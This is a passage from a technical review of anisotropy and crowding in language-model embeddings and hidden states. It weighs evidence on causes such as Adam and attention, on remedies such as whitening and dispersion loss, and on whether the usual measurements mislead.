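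An average over neighbours conceals hubness, which occurs in high dimensions when a few points become the nearest neighbour of a great many others. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, studied hubness and the gap between the best and second-best cosine, using 500 artificial points in up to 10,000 dimensions. The gap shrinks as the dimension grows, and small disturbances can then change which point ranks first. Two embedding spaces may have the same nearest-neighbour cosine even if only one of them has hubs. Counting how often each vector is another's nearest neighbour would distinguish them without further computation.

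The average nearest-neighbour cosine also doesn't measure whether inputs keep the same neighbours after training. Fine-tuning could replace nearly every neighbour and leave the average unchanged. Such changes can be measured with the metric used in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), which is the fraction of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two representations share.

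## The view that crowded embeddings are a defect

People who regard crowding as a defect usually complain that a vector of 768 numbers could express many distinctions, so it seems wasteful for all of a model's vectors to share most of their direction. They also complain that crowding makes cosine similarity hard to use, because unrelated texts already score high. Both complaints imply that spreading the vectors out should help, and researchers have been testing this since the era of static word vectors.

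### From word vectors to GPT-2

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied word2vec, GloVe and similar embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In five English sets of embeddings, the length of the mean vector was between about a quarter and a half of the average vector length. Subtracting the mean did not make the vectors isotropic, because about ten of the 300 principal components still had far more variance than the rest. The top two largely reflected word frequency.

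Mu and Viswanath subtract the mean from every vector and then delete its components along the top few principal directions, about one for every hundred dimensions. This reverses the usual practice, which keeps the strongest directions and discards the weakest as noise. The partition-function score rose from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. The largest gain, from 46 to 52, was for GloVe on a set of rare words, which fits the idea that word frequency had been distorting the cosines. Scores on word analogies rose by only 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because analogies use differences between vectors, which already cancel much of what the vectors share.

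*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) reported a more extreme case in a transformer trained to translate English into German. In its tied embedding table, nearly all pairs of tokens had a positive cosine. Plotted in two dimensions, the rows formed a narrow cone on one side of the origin, whereas word2vec vectors surrounded it. Gao and colleagues argued that this crowding harms both uses of the table, because input rows have little room for differences in meaning and output rows can't separate the candidates for the next token by a wide margin.

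Ethayarajh extended this criticism to hidden states. He measured GPT-2, BERT and the older recurrent model ELMo, and found that the mean cosine between random words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2's last layer, random words were almost parallel. He showed that a high cosine between a word's hidden states in different sentences therefore doesn't prove that context matters little. If those hidden states have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the same word in two sentences is less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average before interpreting any cosine.

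### What high cosines spoil

*Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the practical problem that unrelated sentences often have cosines of 0.4 to 0.7 in BERT-family models. This matters less for search, which only requires the right order, than for a system that links every pair of texts above a fixed threshold. A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million passes the threshold, the system creates half a million false links.

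Cosine can still rank sentence pairs usefully even when the cosines are high. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, measured a mean pairwise cosine of 0.984 for RoBERTa's mean-pooled sentence vectors. Ranking sentence pairs by cosine still gave a correlation of 0.65 with human similarity ratings.

Wagh and Singh mainly studied Mamba-130M, a recurrent model rather than a transformer, whose raw internal states had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.9999. A classifier trained on these states to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Wagh and Singh conclude that its input was effectively constant. That seems too strong, because a classifier trained on the same kind of state got 79% on a two-way sentiment task, where guessing would get about half right. The small differences between the states must therefore carry some information, even though cosine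 similarity is a poor way to extract it.

### How training could create an offset

The usual explanation for crowding in the output table starts with the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, $e_i$ the output row of token $i$, $p_i$ its predicted probability and $t$ the correct next token. Plain gradient descent changes each row by

$$\Delta e_i \propto (\delta_{it}-p_i)\,h,$$

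where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The correct token's row moves towards $h$ and every other row moves away from it. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all its updates point away from some hidden state. If the hidden states have a direction in common, rare tokens all move in roughly the opposite direction. Rare tokens dominate the vocabulary: in the translation data, more than 90% of tokens each made up less than a thousandth of the text.

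Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for a token that never appears in the data. With everything else fixed, the loss keeps falling as the token's row grows without limit in any direction that has a negative inner product with every hidden state. Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states is zero. Layer normalisation, which many transformers apply before the output table, almost guarantees this. It standardises a hidden state so that its coordinates sum to zero, multiplies coordinate $j$ by a learned $g_j$ and adds a learned $b_j$. Every result therefore satisfies

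$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j}=\sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every text. Unless it is zero, all hidden states lie on a flat surface that doesn't pass through the origin. Gao and colleagues showed that, under some smoothness assumptions, the best row for a rare token is close to the best row for a token that never appears. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their rows should be close together. The layer-normalisation step of the argument doesn't apply to Llama or Qwen3, whose normalisation neither subtracts the mean nor adds $b_j$. Their hidden states may still lie away from the origin for other reasons.

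Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. The updates are proportional to $+0.5h$, $-0.3h$ and $-0.2h$, which sum to zero. The updates always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one, so under plain gradient descent the softmax updates never move the mean of the output table.

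Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, divides each update by the square root of the second moment, a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the second moment of a token's row is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, the updates to its row are therefore about 10 times larger for the same gradient. If the third token in the example is that rare, its update becomes $-2h$ and the sum becomes $-1.8h$, so the mean moves away from $h$.

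To test this, they trained models with Coupled Adam, which uses one averaged second moment for all rows of the table and is otherwise the same as Adam. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the mean vector was 82% as long as the average row with standard Adam and 3% as long with Coupled Adam. The correlation between cosines and human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. This is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the offset in tied tables. The evidence is weaker for hidden states, which could crowd together for other reasons, including self-attention.

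Whether removing the offset improves the model is less clear:

| Parameters, training tokens | Partition-function score, standard → coupled | Test loss, standard → coupled | Task accuracy, standard → coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760M, 20B | 0.28 → 0.94 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.50 → 0.96 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
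| 2.6B, 52B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.40 → 0.82 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

The score improves in every row, but the two larger models get worse when trained on roughly the compute-optimal amount of data, and barely improve with four times as much. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the worse results to larger batches, which meant fewer optimisation steps. They trained each of the larger models only once per setting, so the improvements of 0.001 and 0.002 in loss could easily be noise.

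Adding the same vector $a$ to every output row adds $a\cdot h$ to every token's score, and the softmax cancels any amount that all scores share. In an untied output table, such an offset therefore has no effect on the predictions. The margins between tokens, which worried Gao and colleagues, depend only on differences between rows. The complaint about wasted capacity therefore seems wrong for this kind of offset.

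The offset may still make training less stable. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) identifies it as an important factor in logit divergence, where output scores drift to extreme values. In small-scale experiments, centring the output table worked better than weight decay or a penalty on large scores, and about as well as squashing the scores into a fixed range.

### Whitening and spreading penalties

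Repairs fall into two groups: some change the vectors after training, and others change the training. Besides deleting top components, the main example of the former is whitening, which in its ZCA form replaces each vector with

$$z'=C^{-1/2}(z-\bar z).$$

Whitening makes the variance equal in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) uses it to prepare word vectors for a test of social bias, and objects that deleting components discards information and requires a different setting for each model. Whitening avoids both problems, but it stretches low-variance directions along with any noise they contain. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, whitening stretches it a hundred times as much. Whitening also needs more vectors than dimensions, because otherwise $C$ has no inverse.

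Whitening reduces the first-component share to its minimum of $1/d$ on the vectors used to compute $C$, whatever those vectors represent, so a low share after whitening is not evidence of quality. Removing an offset does not guarantee meaningful neighbours either. *Kronecker Embeddings* centred the input tables of six recent models and found that a word's nearest neighbours were still mostly typographic variants. In DeepSeek-V3, the closest tokens to "run" included "Run" and ".run" but not "running" or "runner".

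Gao and colleagues added the mean pairwise cosine of the embedding table to the training loss. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.4 for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English. In a recurrent language model, perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 65.8 to 64.1 (lower is better).

This penalty acts on a shared offset but can miss unequal variance altogether, as the stretched square in the background section shows. Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that, under certain conditions, the narrow cone can persist despite the penalty. In *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, Huang, Huang and colleagues instead steer the output table's singular values towards a slowly falling curve, which spreads the variance over more directions. *A Contrastive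 Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) proposes contrastive training as a remedy for repetitive text.

### Embedding condensation and dispersion loss

*Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, ICML 2026) makes the most thorough recent case for a spreading penalty. The paper uses "condensation" to mean that the hidden states of the tokens in a single text come to point in nearly the same direction. This is narrow-cone collapse within one text rather than across a corpus.

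They computed the mean pairwise cosine at each layer of models from the GPT-2, Bloom and three Qwen families, using 100 Wikipedia texts. It rose sharply with depth in GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, but stayed moderate or fell after an early rise in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. Their main measure is the rank correlation between this mean and layer depth, which shows how consistently the cosine rises, not how high it gets. The correlation is 1 whether the cosine climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 or to 0.99. The average cosine in the last few layers also tended to be lower in larger models, but the pattern was less clear.

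Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, which makes random directions closer to perpendicular. To rule this out as the reason larger models condense less, Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-like models with the same embedding dimension that differed only in the width of their feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. The larger models again condensed less. In checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, the upward trend was strongest before any training, and pretraining reversed it. Training therefore seems to counteract condensation in hidden states, but in the tied tables that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured, the offset grew with more training data.

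If large models resist condensation, a small model might acquire that resistance through distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models distilled from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with their ordinary counterparts and found much the same layer-by-layer trends. They attribute this to distillation matching the student's next-token probabilities to the teacher's without directly constraining the hidden states. Many internal arrangements can produce the same probabilities, so the student can match them without copying the teacher's geometry.

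They therefore penalised condensation directly. For the hidden states $z_i$ of a text, the dispersion loss is

$$L_{\text{disp}}=\log\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\right),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $z_i$ and $z_j$. They compute it at every layer and add it to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.1. The constant $\tau$ determines how much the closest pairs matter. At their setting of 1, a parallel pair contributes 1 to the sum, a perpendicular pair 0.61 and an opposite pair 0.37. The penalty therefore acts on all the angles fairly evenly. At $\tau=0.1$, a perpendicular pair would contribute only 0.007, and the penalty would mostly push nearest neighbours apart. That setting did worse in their tests. So the results support lowering the average cosine within a text, and they are not evidence about nearest-neighbour cosine.

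In the main experiment, they trained four existing models on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with three random seeds each, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Ordinary further training | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

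The penalty added between 0.7 and 1.5 points and increased training time by 3% to 5%. These gains are well above the variation between seeds but much smaller than the gain from using a larger model. Qwen3-0.6B with dispersion loss still scores almost six points below the original Qwen3-1.7B. Liu and colleagues chose the weight and $\tau$ using GPT-2's average on the same ten benchmarks, so the 0.3 to 0.5 points that GPT-2 gained with other settings may be a fairer estimate than 0.7.

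Showing that the gains come from the geometry is harder. Applying the penalty only to the later layers, where condensation is worse, helped GPT-2 more than applying it only to the earlier ones, as one would expect if condensation were the problem. However, periodically resetting the embedding table, a method designed for another purpose, did about as well as dispersion loss on GPT-2, with no statistically significant difference, though it did clearly worse on the other three models. Some of the benefit may come from disturbing training in almost any way, but probably not all of it.

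Liu and colleagues also trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the penalty. The average benchmark score was 34.84 without the penalty and 36.01 with it. Six benchmarks improved and four got worse. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 7.4 points. Excluding TruthfulQA, the average gain would be about 0.5 points instead of 1.2. They report only one run with the penalty and one without, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

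In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) got a similar result using perplexity as the measure instead. Perplexity improved within a single domain and across domains when they added an objective that pushes hidden states apart.

### A negative result and the replies to it

In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) tested three corrections for anisotropy during fine-tuning: the penalty on mean pairwise cosine, spectrum control, and a flow model, which is an invertible network that maps hidden states to an isotropic distribution. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on the nine GLUE language-understanding tasks, and larger encoder-decoder models on translation and summarisation.

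On GLUE, only two of about a hundred comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, roughly what chance would produce. Spectrum control made some models predict the same class for every input. In translation, it raised the output table's isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00, but quality fell from 26.2 to 22.9 BLEU for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. Summaries also got slightly worse. The flow model made little difference to quality and multiplied training time by four to ten. Ding and colleagues advise against isotropy calibration as a way to improve performance.

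Defenders can reply that much of this experiment did not test their claim. The cosine penalty left the isotropy scores for translation and summarisation unchanged to two decimal places, so it could hardly have shown whether greater isotropy helps. The translation model's table was also already fairly isotropic. Spectrum control did change the output table's geometry, but it did so during a short fine-tuning run, after every other layer had adapted to the old geometry. The loss of quality could have come from that disruption rather than from isotropy itself.

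Timing may also matter. Gao and colleagues applied their penalty throughout training, so the rest of the network could adapt to it. *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues, 2026) found that a penalty on small angles reduced collapse and improved translation, where spectrum control had done so badly. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because dispersion loss helped models that had already finished pretraining. Unlike spectrum control, dispersion loss acts on hidden states rather than the output table, and it encourages wider angles without imposing a fixed spectrum. No one seems to have tested the two methods on the same models and tasks, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

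## The view that crowding is normal and often useful

People who defend crowding tend to claim that anisotropy comes from the transformer architecture or from language data, so models will have it whatever their developers do. They also tend to claim that it helps models work. These claims need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

### Does anisotropy come with the architecture?

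The softmax explanation in the previous section depends on rare tokens. Models that read and write single characters have few rare symbols, so they should be nearly isotropic if rare tokens were the only cause of anisotropy. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) computed the mean pairwise cosine of hidden states in five character- or byte-based models. All five were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The three that read and predict only characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the two that predict words or parts of words.

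Language doesn't seem to be the whole cause either, because every layer of every speech transformer they measured had a mean pairwise cosine of at least 0.2. Among image models, most convolutional networks, which don't use self-attention, were isotropic. But the transformer MiT was also isotropic, and the transformer ViT had low cosines in all its layers, so "inherent" seems too strong a word for what they found.

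Godey and colleagues looked for a mechanism by passing vectors through a single untrained transformer block. The outputs had a slightly higher mean pairwise cosine than the inputs, whatever offset the inputs shared. A larger offset also made attention sharper, so that each position put more of its weight on a few others. They then examined training checkpoints of one BERT model. Attention scores are inner products of vectors called queries and keys. During training, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last, while attention became sharper overall. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention, and that the drift helps by making the inner products large.

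This explanation is incomplete. If $q_i=\bar q+q_i'$ and $k_j=\bar k+k_j'$, where bars mark averages, the score is

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q_i'\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k_j'+q_i'\cdot k_j'.$$

The first two terms are the same for every key available to a given query, so the softmax cancels them. Alignment between the average query and the average key therefore can't sharpen attention by itself. A large average query can sharpen attention through the third term, but only if the keys vary along the average query's direction. It then favours the same keys for every query.

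Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, meaning that the vectors are evenly distributed around the origin. They attribute this to the final layer normalisation, which training had tuned towards isotropy. Pythia models are standard transformers trained to predict the next token, so anisotropy is not an inevitable result of either the architecture or the objective.

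The exception may be limited to the end of the network, however. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the first-component share inside Pythia-2.8B and Bloom-3B and found that in both it grew during pretraining and then levelled off. Bloom ties its input and output tables and Pythia doesn't, so weight tying can't be necessary for a dominant direction to develop. The share peaked in the middle layers of decoders but was more even across the layers of encoders such as BERT. A decoder could therefore have a strong dominant direction halfway through and still have well-spread vectors after its final normalisation.

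*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) provides better evidence that attention is involved. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared transformers with Mamba models, which carry context forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention, and measured the first-component share on about 500,000 hidden states per model. One direction dominated in the transformers, including Pythia, but not in the Mamba models. In Jamba2, a hybrid of the two designs, the share rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. Jamba2's layers all had the same training data, so the data can't explain the difference between them. Wagh and Singh's cosine of 0.9999 in Mamba-130M doesn't contradict this result, because they measured the recurrent state inside the layers rather than the hidden states passed between them.

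### Token frequency and gradient directions

Bernas and colleagues look for the cause in token frequency. They treated a model's successive training checkpoints as repeated samples of each token's input vector, and measured how far the samples lay from their average. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In the two EuroBERT encoders, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages and its training on masked words weakened the effect. Part of the correlation may reflect vector length, since earlier work they cite found that frequent tokens have shorter vectors, and a shorter vector moves less for the same proportional change.

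Their theory connects this to training. Suppose that the vectors near some point lie on a smooth curved surface. A vector at a small distance $t$ from the point then departs from the flat tangent plane by an amount proportional to $t^2$. In a linear layer with weights $W$, the gradient of the loss is the average product of an error signal $g$ and the input $x$, measured from that point:

$$\nabla_W L=\mathbb{E}[g\,x^\top].$$

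Updates along the tangent plane can therefore be of order $t$, while updates perpendicular to it can only be of order $t^2$. At $t=0.1$, ignoring constants, the limit on perpendicular updates is about a tenth of the limit on the others. The layer comes to depend more on directions in which its inputs already vary, later gradients follow those directions even more closely, and the imbalance grows. Frequent tokens have small $t$, so the effect should be strongest for them. The derivation gives only upper limits for both kinds of update, so it shows that the perpendicular ones must be small but doesn't show that the others are large.

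Bernas and colleagues tested the theory on ten models. For each model, layer and chosen token, they took hidden states from the first 30% of training and found the main directions in which they varied. They then compared the gradient energy along these directions with the energy along an equal number of perpendicular ones. At the output of OLMo-1B's first block, the energy per direction was about 1,200 times as high along the main directions early in training and 565 times as high late in training. At the last layer of EuroBERT-610M, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6. The ratio usually fell during training, although it rose in several layers of ModernCamemBERT. They conclude that anisotropy forms mainly in early training and that later, smaller updates preserve it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results are compatible with this, since the first component's share of variance in Pythia-1.4B settled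 after about a quarter of training.

The comparison was likely to favour the theory, though, because the perpendicular directions matched the main ones in number but not in variance. The input is a factor in the gradient, so gradients tend to be larger along directions in which the inputs vary more, whether or not the vectors lie on a curved surface. The results suggest that training reinforces directions that are already dominant, but they are weak evidence that curvature or token frequency is the reason.

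None of this makes anisotropy inevitable. As the previous section described, changing one detail of the Adam optimiser removed nearly all of the offset in a tied embedding table.

### The case for usefulness before 2025

The early case that anisotropy helps is now mostly of historical interest, because it concerns word vectors and small encoders. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) supplied the theory, arguing that a set of vectors can't be both isotropic and well clustered, because isotropy requires large distances between all pairs of points and good clusters require small distances within each cluster. A linear classifier does best when all the vectors of a class coincide, as in neural collapse, so training one should reduce isotropy.

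They checked this by training word and sentence vectors directly on four classification tasks. IsoScore fell as the classes separated, and its correlation with the silhouette score, which measures class separation, ranged from −0.81 to −0.98. They measured both scores only on the training data and acknowledge that their mathematics isn't thorough.

The general claim is false. If each corner of the square in the background section is a class of a hundred identical vectors, the clusters are perfect, yet the variance is equal in both directions. The conflict depends on the number of classes relative to the number of dimensions. After centring, the means of $K$ classes span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Four classes can fill a plane evenly. If two classes in 768 dimensions each shrink to a point, all the variance lies on one line and the first-component share is 100%. So the conflict is real for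 tasks with few labels, which are common in narrow fine-tuning.

The main experimental evidence came from a penalty called I-STAR, which Rudman and Eickhoff introduced in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*. It adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star).$$

IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that stays reliable on small batches by mixing each batch's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample. A positive $\lambda$ makes the hidden states more isotropic, and a negative one makes them less so. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks with five random seeds each, and the best $\lambda$ was negative every time.

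I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, but the median gain was only about 0.3 points. ALBERT improved from 71.3% to 72.6% on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, while DistilBERT fell from 87.4% to 86.3% on QNLI, a question-answering task. I-STAR also had two extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances to score well. The trend across values of $\lambda$ is more convincing. Scores tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on RTE, the question-answering task SQuAD and the sentence-similarity task STS-B.

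Rudman and Eickhoff note that fine-tuning leaves a model little time to adapt to a new geometry. Isotropy imposed throughout pretraining might therefore do no harm. The same objection applies to the negative results of Ding and colleagues in the previous section, and it limits what we can conclude from either experiment about pretrained models in general.

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, tested whether anisotropic sentence vectors could still form meaningful groups. They found that anisotropy had only a limited effect, whether they compared the vectors by direction or by distance. This is better evidence that anisotropy is harmless than that it is useful, although Mickus and colleagues describe the study as showing that high anisotropy produces good clusters.

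### Removing the largest channels

The strongest-looking evidence from 2026 comes from removing channels, which are single coordinates of the hidden state. In *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) averaged each channel's activation over a set of maths prompts and selected the channels whose average was unusually far from zero (more than six median absolute deviations above the median). These made up 4.2% of the channels in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 4.4% after supervised fine-tuning on maths. The researchers then removed these channels in every layer and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

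| Channels removed | Perplexity, pretrained | Perplexity, fine-tuned on maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.84 | 10.44 |
| Selected channels | 3.9 million | 2.4 million |
| Equal number of random other channels | 31.2 | 38.0 |
| Selected channels, vector length restored | 2.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Random other channels, vector length restored | 29.2 | 35.1 |

The model can't work without the selected channels, but they don't seem to carry much information about whether a particular answer is right. Hidden states from correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems occupied almost the same subspace within these channels, and differed more in the other channels.

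In a second experiment, Jha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with reinforcement learning. They used SphereGate, a method that freezes the model and trains only a multiplier for each channel. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.5% to 70.0% when all the channels could change, and to 69.4% when the selected channels stayed fixed. Training only the selected channels gave 65.1%. Training an equal number of other channels gave 67.5%, so the small number of selected channels explains only part of the difference. Jha and colleagues conclude that anisotropy is "a division of labor", in which the selected channels keep text coherent and the others adapt to reasoning tasks.

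The perplexities of several million are a reason for caution. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model does far worse, which means it gives high probability to wrong tokens. Losing information would make a model spread its probability more evenly, so the damaged model looks more like one running outside its normal range.

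One likely reason is the normalisation step, which divides each hidden state by its root-mean-square size before the next layer processes it. Suppose the selected channels hold 99% of a vector's squared length. Removing them shrinks the vector tenfold, so normalisation makes every remaining channel ten times larger than it would otherwise have been. Restoring the vector's length after removal doesn't prevent this, because normalisation produces the same output either way. Random channels hold much less of the length, so removing them causes much less distortion. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their control matches the number of channels removed but not their squared length.

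A more informative test would replace each selected channel with its average value. If perplexity then stayed low, the model would depend on the channels' constant offset and not on how they vary between texts. The rule selects channels by their mean, not their variance, so the results apply to the offset behind high cosines but not directly to the first-component share, which doesn't depend on the mean.

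### Isotropy cliffs

Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, studied variance instead. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and measured the IsoScore of the last token's hidden state at each layer. Averaged over tasks, isotropy rose through the early layers, peaked, and then dropped sharply from one layer to the next, a drop they call an isotropy cliff. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten components' share of the variance rose from 38% to 63% at the cliff.

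The questions began to cluster by correct answer letter at the same point. On ARC-Easy science questions, decoding the answer directly from Qwen3-8B's hidden states gave 33% accuracy just before the cliff and 96% just after it. Across tasks, prompt formats and numbers of worked examples, a steeper drop in IsoScore went with higher accuracy (the rank correlation between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy was −0.84).

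Coskun and colleagues tested whether the drop matters by deleting the top ten principal components, using Mu and Viswanath's method from the previous section. They deleted them either just before the cliff or just after it, where the deletion prevents the drop in isotropy. For comparison, they also added the components instead of subtracting them, which usually made the hidden states less isotropic. The accuracies below are for OpenBookQA's science questions.

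| Model | No change | Removed before the cliff | Removed after the cliff | Added after the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.9% | 77.3% | 41.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 69.4% | 45.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 57.2% | 43.6% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.4% | 62.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% |

Coskun and colleagues take the losses in the fourth column as causal evidence that the cliff is important. But removing the components not only raises isotropy, it also deletes the directions that hold the answer, which would lower accuracy whatever happened to isotropy. Before the intervention, decoding directly from the layer after the cliff gave between 35% and 82% accuracy, depending on the model. Afterwards it gave between 26% and 30%, close to guessing.

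The last column separates the two effects somewhat better, because adding the components lowers isotropy without deleting anything. Adding them changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.4 points. If low isotropy were useful in itself, one might expect some improvement, unless the models' isotropy was already at the ideal level.

Qwen3-8B is another problem for the causal reading. Its answer clusters disappeared after the removal but re-formed around layer 28 instead of layer 24, and it lost only three points. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, there was usually no cliff. Isotropy rose slightly between the same two layers of Qwen3-8B in all twelve conditions, yet the model's accuracy still reached 51.5% on questions with about seven options each.

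The correlation with accuracy could therefore come largely from difficulty. When a model can answer the questions, its hidden states separate into a few groups, which concentrates the variance in a few directions, as in the argument about class means above. When it can't, the states separate less. Within a single task, steeper cliffs don't always go with better results. Without worked examples, Qwen3-8B scored 74.2% on the medical questions of HEAD-QA with one prompt format and 73.4% with another, although the drop was three times as large with the second. The cliff may be a good sign that the model has settled on an answer without being the cause.

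### Reliance and dominance

Both removal experiments show that models rely on certain directions, but not that it helps for those directions to be dominant. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and we multiply one coordinate by 10 and divide every weight applied to it by 10. Leaving normalisation aside, the network's output and the damage from deleting that coordinate stay the same, but the first-component share rises from 0.13% to 11.5%. The damage from deleting a direction therefore doesn't show how dominant it needs to be.

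Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's comparison also makes it harder to argue that dominance is necessary. Mamba models perform about as well as transformers at language modelling without a dominant direction. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to read facts from the hidden states, such as a person's occupation, removing the top principal components reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both architectures, so the transformers' dominant direction didn't hold an unusual share of this information. This is compatible with the losses that Jha and colleagues found, because a direction can carry little information about any particular fact and still keep attention or normalisation in its working range. The comparison also doesn't show that a transformer could do without a dominant direction, since attention may need one even though Mamba layers don't.

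Experiments that change the geometry during training address the question more directly, and they have found mostly small effects in both directions. I-STAR's small gains came from making variance less even. Of the methods covered in the previous section, dispersion loss brought modest gains by widening angles, and Coupled Adam made embedding tables much more isotropic with little consistent effect on accuracy. These results are compatible because they involve different vectors and different kinds of anisotropy. The claim that a dominant first component is useful needs evidence from otherwise identical transformers pretrained with different first-component shares and compared on the same tasks, but no one seems to have run that experiment.

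## The view that the measurements mislead

Under the previous two views, a high cosine or a large first-component share describes the whole set of embeddings. Sceptics argue that a few coordinates or a few unusual tokens can produce either number even when the rest of the representation is well spread.

### A few coordinates can dominate cosine

The classic evidence comes from models released in 2018 and 2019, so the exact figures are now mostly history, but the method still applies. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

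$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, which shows how much each coordinate contributes to the mean pairwise cosine.

| Model and layer | Mean pairwise cosine | Part from the top coordinate | Part from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
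| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |

The four transformers have 768 coordinates each, so each coordinate would contribute 0.13% if all contributed equally. The narrow cone in these layers therefore comes mostly from one to three coordinates with values far from zero.

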